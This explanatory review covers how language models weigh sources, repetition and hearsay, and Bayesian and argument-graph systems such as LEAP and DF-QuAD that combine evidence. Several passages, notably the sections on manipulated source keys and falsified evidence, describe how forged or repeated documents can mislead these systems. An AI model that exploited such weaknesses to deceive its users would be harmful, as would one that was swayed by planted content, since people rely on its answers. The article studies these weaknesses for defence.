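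The tested models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the newest is more than a year old. Newer models were better at resisting false claims but no more sensitive to a source's reliability. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the correlation between the change in the answer and the accuracy of the claim rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while the correlation with the site's reliability fell from 0.06 to 0.03.

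### Knowing which source is better

In Learn2Discern, a model has to rely on what it learned about a news site in training. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) instead puts the source's record in the prompt, and tests newer models. In one part of the study, two sources disagree about which of two states is true. One source's earlier reports were right 7 times out of 8, and the other's were right 4 times out of 8. The researchers then swap the two records and leave everything else unchanged.

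With only two possible states, a source that is right half the time provides no information. A reader who wants the more probable state should therefore follow the source with the better record, and change sides whenever the records are swapped. Most of the stronger models could name the better source in 99% to 100% of cases when asked directly. The swap, however, changed their choices by very different amounts:

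| Model | Named the better source | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

So GPT-6 Sol no longer has the problem in this set-up. Qwen3.8-27B has the same information and can state it, but doesn't use it when making choices.

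Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem in two slightly older Qwen models of the same size, where the swap originally changed choices by 1.0 and 4.6 points. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose just before the question raised the effect to 25.6 and 13.6 points. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made no reliable further difference. When a general rule for weighing evidence was added to that record, the effect rose to about 65 points in both models. This suggests that a formal method needs to tell the model how to use the evidence as well as set it out neatly. A smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters hardly responded to a source's record under any of these prompts.

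Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with an exact Bayesian benchmark. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options, and added a hint that some source thought the answer was, say, C. In part of the study the prompt declared how often the source was right. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It then says C with probability r if C is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if another option is correct, so the likelihood ratio for C is

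$$LR = \frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At r = 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the hint should have no effect. At 5% the ratio is about 1/6, so the hint is evidence against C. At 95% the ratio is 57.

Guo and colleagues asked a model each question hundreds of times, with and without a hint suggesting one of the options, to estimate the odds the model gave to that option. They tested Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, varying the declared accuracy of the hint's source from 0% to 100%. Both models moved towards the suggested option on average, even when the declared accuracy was at or below chance. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the hint's effect on the odds by about 360, but it multiplied the effect by only 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

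The models could move away from an option when the hint said outright that it was wrong, so they were not simply drawn to any option the prompt mentioned. They still moved slightly towards the suggestion when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". In another test, Guo and colleagues put the hint inside a mock web passage with an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the hint's effect but did not remove it. Both models have only about 2 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger ones, which the researchers could not test because each question takes hundreds of runs.

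A model can even adopt an answer that it rejects when asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models in separate trials to check a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer supplied as outside evidence. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. An assistant might similarly say that a certificate looks forged when asked about the certificate, but rely on it when asked about the factory.

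### Hearsay

Sometimes the prompt says only that the information came from another person. To measure how much this matters, Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a scene, a statement about it and one new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The new sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

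Each of the 15 set-ups paired a model with a way of running it. In all of them, information presented as learned moved the probability in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 set-ups, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the information came from "someone". The reduction was 5.4 points out of 25.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3.1 out of 22.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

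These figures can't show whether the discount is too small, because that depends on how often such a speaker would be wrong, which the dataset doesn't include. It is more worrying that the share of answers that moved the wrong way rose when the information was hearsay, from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An unreliable report should have a smaller effect than a reliable one, but it should not have the opposite effect unless the speaker is more likely to say something when it is false than when it is true. Some of these reversals may be random variation, which can reverse a small movement more easily than a large one.

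### Repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied which kinds of sources language models prefer and whether repetition can change that preference. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset, so that no model could already know the answers, and created altered versions of their details. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and they measured how much the model's answer shifted when they attributed each table to a source. They tested 13 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

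The models mostly produced the same ranking, with government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. When the prompt included "Can't be answered" as a third option, only one model gave it more than half the probability, although the prompt contained nothing that could settle the dispute.

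In the factory case, such a ranking would favour the certificate over the former inspector. That is reasonable if the certificate is genuine, but the ranking depends on the label, and a forger can copy the inspectorate's name onto a PDF.

Asking a model which sources are credible also doesn't reliably show an auditor how it will treat them. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' behaviour. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was significant and in the same direction as the behaviour, but in 38 it was significantly reversed. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but older people over younger ones when asked.

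To test repetition, Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users in three ways:

- One user's table appears twice. This adds no evidence, but it shifted the answer towards the user's claim by an average of 30 percentage points, and every model then preferred that claim to the government's.
- Two different users each have their own copy of the table. The shift was 34 points, and again every model changed sides.
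- One table names both users as its sources. The shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government.

The models responded more to how often the text appeared than to how many people vouched for it. A table that names two users is better evidence than one user's table printed twice if the two checked the fact independently, but it affected the models much less. A Bayesian network prevents repeated text from being double counted. In the factory case, double counting would lead a model to treat the copied news article as a second source.

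Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer as the original model would have answered without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source was compared with an unattributed claim, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the model had learned something more general than a list of names.

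Schuster and colleagues accept that deleting duplicates before the model reads them would work for their identical tables. But real copies differ in wording, and deleting every document that agrees with another would also remove genuine confirmation.

Newer models are generally harder to fool, but the improvement is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues separately tested three changes that a reader could confuse: repeating a report, having a second person pass on the same report, and replacing that shared report with a second, independent observation. Only the last adds evidence. The table shows how many percentage points each change shifted the models' choices.

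| Model | Same report repeated | Second person, same observation | Second, independent observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | 7 | 35 |

GPT-5.4 handled repeated reports almost exactly as it should. For Claude Opus 4.7, repeating a report and adding a second messenger together shifted choices by as much as an independent observation did. GPT-6 Sol shifted the other way when a report was repeated, which is hard to justify, since a repeated report is no worse than a single one. But GPT-5.4 almost ignored the sources' records, while GPT-6 Sol followed them perfectly, so a good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on another.

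### When a source is worth consulting

Kawada and Kellis found, in more than ten million trials with 12 models, that the same outside evidence could improve a weaker model's answers and make a stronger model's worse. Giving each source a fixed trust score for every model to follow would be simple, but it could therefore make some models' answers worse.

Suppose a source is right 80% of the time. A model that always adopts the source's answer gains 20 percentage points of accuracy if it is right 60% of the time by itself, and loses 15 if it is right 95% of the time. A perfect Bayesian would not lose accuracy on average, because it would also consider how likely its own answer was to be right. For example, suppose there are two possible answers and the source disagrees with the stronger model, whose odds of being right by itself are 19 to 1. The source's likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so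 the model's odds fall to 19/4 = 4.75 to 1, and it should keep its answer.

Kawada and Kellis found that models give too little weight to what they already believe. In their formula, with w as the weight on the model's initial odds,

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{initial odds})^{w} \times \text{effect of the evidence}$$

A Bayesian has w = 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in every model for which it was estimated. With w = 0.4, initial odds of 19 to 1 count as only 19<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 3.2 to 1. A source with a ratio of 4 is then enough to change the model's answer, even though the model was probably right.

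A single score also ignores which mistakes a source makes. If a source is right with probability r, and q is the share of its mistakes that take the form of answer v when the truth is y, then a report of v has the ratio

$$LR = \frac{r}{(1-r)\,q}$$

for v over y. If the mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong options, q = 1/3 and this becomes the benchmark that Guo and colleagues used. But mistakes often follow a pattern. Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator that reports 137. Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time. If half of its mistakes are 10 too high, a report of 137 has a ratio of 18 over 127. If its mistakes are spread evenly over 1,000 numbers, the same report has a ratio of 9,000. One trust score of 0.9 can't represent both.

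Kawada and Kellis found that a source that makes the same mistakes as the model does more harm than one that makes random mistakes equally often, because the model already rates the wrong answer as plausible and treats the source's report as support for it. In the factory case, if a second copy of the model summarized the certificate, its summary would be a poor check on the first copy's reading.

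Fixed trust scores need testing with the model that will use them, on the kind of question it will face, and again whenever that model is replaced. A likelihood ratio for a particular report is easier to reuse because it describes only the source, while the prior odds reflect the model's own competence. But someone still has to estimate the source's typical mistakes and check whether the model shares them.

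### How much evidence is behind a belief

Models also have trouble keeping track of how much evidence they have seen. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine openly available models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of 64 results or a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. A Bayesian with no strong initial view would count the old results as 64 tosses in either form, so 16 new tosses would make up a fifth of the total.

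The models gave the 64 results the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they saw the list, and of 9 to 151 when they saw the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. A model might therefore give the right probability now but change it far too much, or hardly at all, after reading the next document. If an assistant condenses a long search into notes, their wording could determine how much a later check of the inspectorate's register changes its answer.

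Models weighed the results much more accurately when they wrote out the counts in their reasoning before answering. They then gave the same 64 results the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the results came as a list or a summary. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong, but a reader can check that count against the list.

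## Using a language model inside a Bayesian calculation

Models weigh results more accurately when they write out the counts, so a natural next step is to do the arithmetic outside the model. The model reads one document at a time and judges which answer it supports and how strongly. A fixed formula, usually Bayes' rule, then combines the judgements. Anyone can rerun the formula, and its conclusion has to follow from the recorded judgements. When a model supplies both the judgements and the conclusion, the two may not match. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tests for this mismatch by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate a prior, the likelihoods and a posterior, then comparing that posterior with the one implied by their prior and likelihoods.

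*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work this way. LEAP runs after another program has searched the web, so it affects only how the evidence is turned into an answer.

### From documents to a forecast

LEAP first sets a prior without using the documents, because using them in the prior would count their evidence twice. If the question has a reliable numerical history, such as a share price, LEAP calculates the prior from that history. Otherwise, a model estimates the prior from background knowledge, or LEAP starts from a neutral prior.

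The model then reads each document in a separate call that includes the question but no other documents and no running total. It labels how strongly the document supports or opposes each possible answer, and a fixed table converts the labels into probabilities. For questions that can have several right answers, "strong support" means the document has a probability of about 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. Strong opposition has a ratio of 1/5.7, and an irrelevant document has a ratio of about 1. For numerical questions, the model extracts a figure from the document, and another table sets the margin of error from details such as the document's age and the quality of its source.

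The model also returns a source key, a short phrase that identifies where the document's information came from. Two articles about the same report should get the same key. LEAP groups documents with matching keys and keeps only one from each group.

A model may label the same document differently on different attempts, so LEAP can repeat each call, up to ten times in the main tests. If the labels disagree, it moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. It then combines the remaining documents by a formula, which for a yes/no question is

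$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_i LR_i^{\,w_i}$$

The weight wᵢ depends on the kind of evidence the document provides. If every weight is 1, this is Bayes' rule for conditionally independent items.

Suppose LEAP analysed the factory case from even prior odds, with every weight equal to 1. The model labels the certificate, the press release and the article as strong support for a pass, and the former inspector's statement as strong opposition. If the model gives the article and the press release the same key, LEAP drops one of them, and the posterior odds are 5.7 × 5.7 × 1/5.7 = 5.7, a probability of 0.85. If it fails to link them and gives them different keys, LEAP counts both, and the odds are 32, a probability of 0.97.

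Finally, LEAP recalculates the answer without each document in turn and reports the difference as that document's contribution, so a reader who doubts a document can see how much depends on it. In one test, the task was to identify a cathedral from clues about its age, grave slabs and position by a river. A model that read all the evidence together gave Christ Church a probability of 0.85. LEAP gave the correct answer, St. Canice's, a probability of 0.54. A document about the grave slabs had raised that probability by 0.25, and a search result about Christ Church had lowered it by the same amount.

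### Tests of LEAP

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a baseline in which the same model reads the same evidence in one prompt and gives a forecast. Of the 347 questions they used, 157 came from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark, and 190 came from GAIA and BrowseComp, which test whether an AI system can find information. The main measure was FutureX's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers both multiple-choice and numerical answers.

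LEAP raised this score by 4 to 18 percentage points for all five models tested, and raised multiple-choice accuracy by 2 to 8 points. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 Fast, none of which is among today's strongest. Chen and colleagues also applied LEAP to evidence that four existing agent frameworks (DeerFlow, Hermes, OpenClaw and MiroFlow) had gathered. The headline score rose by 7 to 14 points. Accuracy stayed at 35% for DeerFlow and rose for the other three.

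The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. It improved for three of the five models, worsened from 0.231 to 0.237 for DeepSeek, and was practically unchanged for Gemini.

For a closer look, Chen and colleagues took 60 of the questions and ran them with GPT-5.4 mini. They measured calibration error, which is the typical gap between a system's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is right. LEAP reduced it from 0.184 to 0.088. A related measure, which counts only the gaps where confidence was too high, fell from 0.317 to 0.150. They then removed parts of LEAP one at a time:

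| Version | Headline score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.651 | 0.184 |
| Baseline with LEAP's prior | 0.674 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.643 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.709 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated calls | 0.714 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.728 | 0.088 |

The prior matters most, and without it LEAP scores below the baseline. But giving the baseline the same prior closes less than a third of the gap between them, so the separate readings and the formula must account for much of the improvement. Grouping by source affects the headline score modestly but calibration greatly, as one would expect if repeated reports make a forecast too confident. With only 60 questions, some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

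Chen and colleagues use the calibration results to explain the mixed Brier scores. They argue that the baseline puts most of its probability on one answer, which gives it a good Brier score when it is right but makes it badly overconfident when it is wrong. This may be so, but the calibration results cover only GPT-5.4 mini, whose Brier score improved, and not DeepSeek or Gemini.

LEAP used about 11,500 tokens (words or parts of words) per question after the search, twice as many as the baseline's 5,700. Without its repeated calls, LEAP used about 5,900 tokens and kept four-fifths of the improvement in the headline score. The baseline, when given LEAP's prior and averaged over two forecasts, used slightly more tokens than full LEAP but scored only 0.674.

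### Other divisions of labour

Other systems differ in how much of the work they give the model. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to identify the factors that matter to a decision. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) has a model fill in the probability tables of a Bayesian network. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which predicts events and leaves nearly all of the work to the model.

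| System | What the model supplies | What a formula computes |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Support labels and a source key for each document; sometimes the prior | The probability of each answer |
| BIRD | Relevant factors, rough judgements about combinations of them, and which ones a description mentions | A number for each factor, and the final probability |
| Model-filled network tables | Every probability in the tables | Corrections from data, and all updating |
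| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | A running probability and notes on the evidence | The average of several runs |

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a charging station at some location. BIRD's model lists factors, such as how easy the site is to reach, and the values each can take. It then considers 128 random combinations of these values and describes the case for building in each as anything from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts the phrases to percentages and searches for one number pⱼ per factor value that best reproduces them under the formula

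$$P(\text{build}) = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

For example, two factors at 0.75 each give a combined probability of 0.9. To assess a real site, the model only has to identify which factor values the site's description implies. BIRD averages over the factors that the description doesn't mention.

Feng and colleagues tested this on pairs of descriptions that favoured the same outcome. People had judged which description favoured it more, or whether the two were equal. BIRD's probabilities, from a Llama model, agreed fairly well with these judgments (an F1 score of 0.59), while GPT-4's direct estimates scored 0.29, below the 0.33 expected from guessing. When the task was to choose the more likely outcome, BIRD beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning on all three datasets with Llama 3.1 but on only one of three with Llama 2.

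BIRD cannot give an answer when the description mentions none of its factors. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding more factors reduces this problem but makes it less plausible that the factors are independent. Its system uses a model to group related factors under hidden causes, much as the concealment node connects the factory's certificate and press release. BIRD also treats the description as true, so if it were told that the factory had a certificate, it would have no way to record that the certificate might be forged.

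Nafar and colleagues used 80 published Bayesian networks, from fields such as medicine and finance, with the arrows between variables already drawn. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, filled in the probability tables with values closer to the published ones than if every outcome had been given equal probability. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3, did worse than ordinary ones. The networks were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

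The tables became much better with a little data. If the model gives a probability q and an analyst observes an outcome c times in n cases, the combined estimate is

$$p = \frac{\alpha q + c}{\alpha + n}$$

where α is the number of cases that the model's opinion is worth. Suppose a model estimates that 10% of failing companies would conceal the failure, and the analyst sets α at 10. If 5 of 20 failing companies turn out to have concealed theirs, the estimate rises to (1 + 5)/30, or 20%. This would lower the factory network's probability of a pass from 0.52 to 0.35. In Nafar and colleagues' tests, a model's estimates with 3 simulated cases were closer to the published tables than 30 cases without a model.

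Models can also propose the arrows, but they are less reliable in large networks. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), the model with the best prompt exactly reproduced a small medical network called Asia, but made an average of about 36 errors in a larger insurance network.

### Extracting variables from case files

Even with a good network, someone has to find the facts to enter in it. Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2026), in *CHARLIE*, describe a system that extracts facts from reports for the forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District. It runs an openly available model, Qwen3-32B, on the institute's own computers, so confidential files never leave the building. The system queries the model separately for each detail in each report, so extracting 10 details from 2,000 reports takes 20,000 queries. It stores each answer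 with a link to the source document, and records a blank if it finds nothing. Another step checks for missing or inconsistent entries before analysts review the result.

The institute has used CHARLIE to extract details such as the place, type of collision and severity of injuries from about 2,000 traffic accident reports a year. The results have supported four annual reports and helped to locate dangerous stretches of road. A second case study used CHARLIE to look for patterns in reports on the killing of women, for example in the weapons used and the relationship between victim and offender.

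Carneiro and colleagues give no error rates for either study, and CHARLIE doesn't yet calculate any probabilities. They suggest that a Bayesian model could later use the extracted details as variables. Error rates would matter a great deal in such a model. Suppose an inspectorate used the system to count how often failed factories had a certificate marked "passed". If the true rate were 0.1% but the system misread 1% of files, it would report about 1.1%. The certificate's likelihood ratio would then appear to be about 86 instead of 950.

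### Arbitrary likelihoods

Chen and colleagues chose LEAP's values of 0.85 and 0.15 in advance rather than measuring them as frequencies, and did not tune them to individual questions. They found that the exact values made little difference on average. When they halved or doubled the effect of every document, the headline score fell only from 0.728 to 0.718 or 0.721.

In a single case it can matter much more. Halving the strength of the evidence in the factory example lowers the probability of a pass from 0.85 to 0.70, and doubling it raises the probability to 0.97. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would answer "passed" only when the strength is doubled, and would otherwise decline to answer. The labels are also coarse. A certificate and a press release both labelled as strong support get the same ratio unless a later adjustment separates them, even though a company can issue a press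 release much more easily than it can forge a certificate.

Murphy tried a different way of getting likelihoods from a model. The model rated from 0 to 10 how typical a set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating to avoid zeros, then divided one by the other to get the likelihood ratio. On 80 forecasting questions, this method scored 63.11 out of 100, only slightly better than the 63.08 for the prior alone. Even that gain required raising every ratio to the power of 0.05, which shrinks the largest possible ratio from 21 to 1.16. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio was worse, because its answers were inflated and often in the wrong direction.

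By contrast, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster scored 70.4 on the same evidence. It searches the web for up to ten steps. After each step, the model revises its own probability and its notes for and against, and a reader can see each revision but can't recalculate it.

LEAP and Murphy's experiment therefore give conflicting evidence on whether a formula makes forecasts more accurate. One likely reason is that they use different questions to prompt the model. LEAP has the model judge which answer a document supports. A long page of search results may look about equally typical whichever way the event turns out, even if one sentence in it is decisive. The better-established advantage of a fixed formula is that other people can check and change its inputs.

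### Reading documents one at a time

Reading each document in isolation keeps one from affecting how the model reads the next, but it also hides connections between them. Suppose the press release says the inspection took place a week after the date on the factory's certificate. Each document looks normal by itself, and only a reader who sees both would suspect a forgery. A model that reads the press release without the certificate can't account for the mismatch in the likelihood ratio it assigns.

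Murphy's results suggest that context helps. The score rose from 63.1 to 65.7 when the model rated shortened search results with the earlier summaries and its notes in view. A system that read each page separately might also have missed a connection the model made when forecasting whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model held its probability at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches. Then, without finding anything new, it combined two earlier clues that the site's maps were static images, which take years to update, and lowered the probability to 0.28. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

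Models also seem to be better at comparing items than at rating them separately. In Feng and colleagues' test, GPT-4's score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 when it saw both descriptions at once and only had to choose between them. One compromise would be to keep LEAP's separate calls and add another that checks only for contradictions and shared origins among the documents. The analyst could then add a node or an arrow for each one found.

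### Wrong and manipulated source keys

Keeping one document per source is correct if the others are exact copies, but it discards evidence if they are partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measures this loss using invented cases in which two sources each give three reports on a yes/no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. If one source's three reports agree, they provide as much evidence as three independent reports when their errors are unrelated, but only as much as one when they are copies. When the correlation between errors is 0.3, they provide as much as 1.7 independent reports.

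Shao and colleagues then told models to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. An inspector who tests three air samples, for example, is one source, but the second and third samples still add evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were unrelated, but more accurate when the reports were copies. LEAP's grouping improved its results overall, presumably because many web pages are copies.

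The keys can also be wrong. LEAP's model has to name a document's source without seeing the other documents, so it may describe the same source in two different ways. A forger can cause the same error deliberately. A forged certificate names the inspectorate as its issuer, so a model would probably give it the inspectorate's key and treat it as separate from the company's press release. If the two documents shared a key, as they should because both came from the company, the factory's odds would be 1 instead of 5.7, a probability of 0.5. If the forgery got the same key as the inspectorate's real register entry, LEAP would keep only one of the two and could discard the real entry.

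Grouping documents by website is harder to manipulate in this way, because a program can read the web address without relying on the text. On the 60 questions, its calibration error (0.080) was slightly lower than that of source keys, but its headline score (0.719) was also slightly lower. It would miss the factory's copied article, because it is on a different site from the press release.

Keys also don't connect the documents to the prior. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, LEAP had to forecast the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026. It based its prior on recent daily highs and centred it on $250.74. It then counted a document that gave the previous day's high, also $250.74, as new evidence, which looks like double counting. Without that document, the standard deviation of the forecast would be $6.40 instead of $5.70. The published calculation is detailed enough for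 an outsider to find and correct the problem.

### Falsified evidence

Chen and colleagues did not add forged or altered documents to any of their tests. Forecasting and browsing questions involve many irrelevant, outdated and mistaken pages, but usually nobody wrote them to deceive the system. The improvement in calibration may therefore not hold in a case like the factory's, where one side has a motive to lie.

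LEAP's safeguards deal mainly with the language model's reading mistakes. Ten calls to the model about a convincing forgery would probably all return "strong support", and LEAP would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. For some numerical questions, LEAP also rejects figures more than four standard deviations from the prior. In the Apple example, this removed an analyst's target price of $190, which the model had mistaken for an estimate of the next day's high. But a careful liar would choose a plausible figure, and the rule could reject a true report of a sudden crash.

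The fixed ratios provide some protection. A ratio of 5.7 means that even a strong document would turn up 15% of the time if the answer were wrong, so one forgery can't settle a question that started at even odds. But three forgeries with different keys would have a combined ratio of about 180. To account for deception properly, the model would also need to estimate the chance of forgery if the document's claim were false. Researchers could test this by adding forgeries to LEAP's existing evidence, some with misleading source names, and measuring how much the answers and their calibration changed.

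## Using a language model inside a formal argument graph

LEAP has to assign every document a likelihood ratio, and its designers chose the ratios in advance. An argument graph doesn't need likelihood ratios. It records which arguments attack or support which others, and a fixed rule then determines which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is. Readers of a hand-drawn chart have to make that judgment themselves. A language model can draft the argument graph, and a short program can apply the rule.

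### Attack and defence

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the simplest graphs, which contain only arguments and attacks between them. The rule for accepting arguments ignores their content. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers.

Dung illustrates this with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker blames the other's government for blocking negotiations, because it doesn't recognise the first speaker's government. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, so these two arguments attack each other. The first then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This third argument attacks the second speaker's argument and goes unanswered.

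The most cautious set of arguments to accept is the grounded extension. A program finds it by starting with nothing and repeatedly accepting every argument that the current set defends:

$$E_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E_{k+1} = \{a : E_k \text{ attacks every attacker of } a\}$$

In the quarrel, the program accepts the remark about terrorism in the first round because no argument attacks it. In the second round, it accepts the original complaint because the remark defends it. The third round adds nothing, so the program stops.

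If a graph contains only two arguments and they attack each other, the grounded extension is empty. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was probably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other is that he probably was one because he was a Quaker. A less cautious rule selects the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. Here it selects two sets, one for each view of Nixon.

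In the factory example, the former inspector's statement contradicts each of the other three documents. If every contradiction counts as an attack in both directions, the grounded extension is empty. This describes the dispute fairly but doesn't help resolve it. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) therefore lets only the more credible of two contradictory items attack the other.

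Suppose a model scores the credibility of the certificate at 0.9, the former inspector's statement at 0.7, the press release at 0.5 and the article at 0.4. The certificate then attacks the statement, and the statement attacks the press release and the article. Nothing attacks the certificate, so the procedure accepts it in the first round. In the second round it accepts the press release and the article, because the certificate attacks their only attacker. The procedure therefore accepts all three "passed" documents and rejects the statement.

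If the analyst suspects forgery and lowers the certificate's score to 0.6, the statement becomes the most credible item. It then attacks the other three and nothing attacks it, so only the statement survives.

The result depends entirely on the order of the scores. The rule accepts all three documents if the certificate scores 0.71 and rejects them all if it scores 0.69. A tie is worse, because Han and colleagues draw no attack between equally credible items. If the certificate and the former inspector's statement both scored 0.7, the rule would accept both, although they contradict each other.

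The number of documents makes no difference, so a hundred copies of the article could not defeat the former inspector's statement, but neither could a hundred independent witnesses with scores of 0.69.

### Supports and strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework includes supports as well as attacks, and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the program considers any other argument. The program then computes the final strengths with a formula, which in work with language models is most commonly DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate").

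Let v₀ be an argument's base score, and let its supporters have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and its attackers a₁, a₂ and so on. DF-QuAD first combines each side:

$$v_s = 1-\prod_i (1-s_i) \qquad\qquad v_a = 1-\prod_j (1-a_j)$$

It then moves the base score towards 1 or 0, depending on which side is stronger:

$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1-v_0)(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s \ge v_a \\ v_0 - v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_s < v_a \end{cases}$$

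For the claim that the factory passed, with a base score of 0.5 and the original credibility scores, the three supporting documents combine to 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.97. The only attacker has a strength of 0.7. The claim's strength is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.97 - 0.7) = 0.635$$

With the certificate at 0.6, the combined support is 0.88 and the claim's strength is 0.59. The change that reversed the grounded extension lowered the claim's strength by less than 0.05.

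The copied article still counts as a separate supporter. Without it, the two strengths would be 0.625 and 0.55, which are small differences. The copy matters more if the analyst discards the certificate. The press release alone is weaker than the former inspector's statement, so the claim's strength is 0.4. Adding the article raises the combined support to 0.7, which equals the strength of the statement, so the claim's strength becomes 0.5. In systems that treat 0.5 as "true", the copy would change the answer.

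Drawing the graph like the factory chart, where the article supports only the press release, doesn't change the result. The article raises the press release from 0.5 to 0.7, so the combined support is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97 and the claim ends up at 0.635 again. The formula for combining supporters is the one Dempster's rule gives for independent sources who agree, so someone has to remove the copy before applying it.

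Software can look for duplicates. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected arguments from several language models and merged those with similar meanings. Merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. The duplicates were arguments generated by different models, so this doesn't test how well merging handles copied documents.

### Why strengths are not probabilities

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a strength as a degree of acceptability after taking into account the arguments on each side. So a strength of 0.635 doesn't mean that 63.5% of factories with such documents passed.

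The difference is clearest for a poor source. On a yes/no question, a report from a source that is right half the time should leave a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Under DF-QuAD, a single supporter with a score of 0.5 raises the claim's score from 0.5 to 0.75. A supporter with a score of 0.4 still raises it to 0.7, although a report from a source that is right 40% of the time is evidence for the opposite answer.

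The strength also depends on the choice of formula. The main alternative, quadratic energy, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the total E is positive, the result is

$$\text{strength} = v_0 + (1-v_0)\,\frac{E^2}{1+E^2}$$

and if E is negative, the same fraction lowers the base score instead. In the factory example, E is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 1.1, which gives a strength of 0.77.

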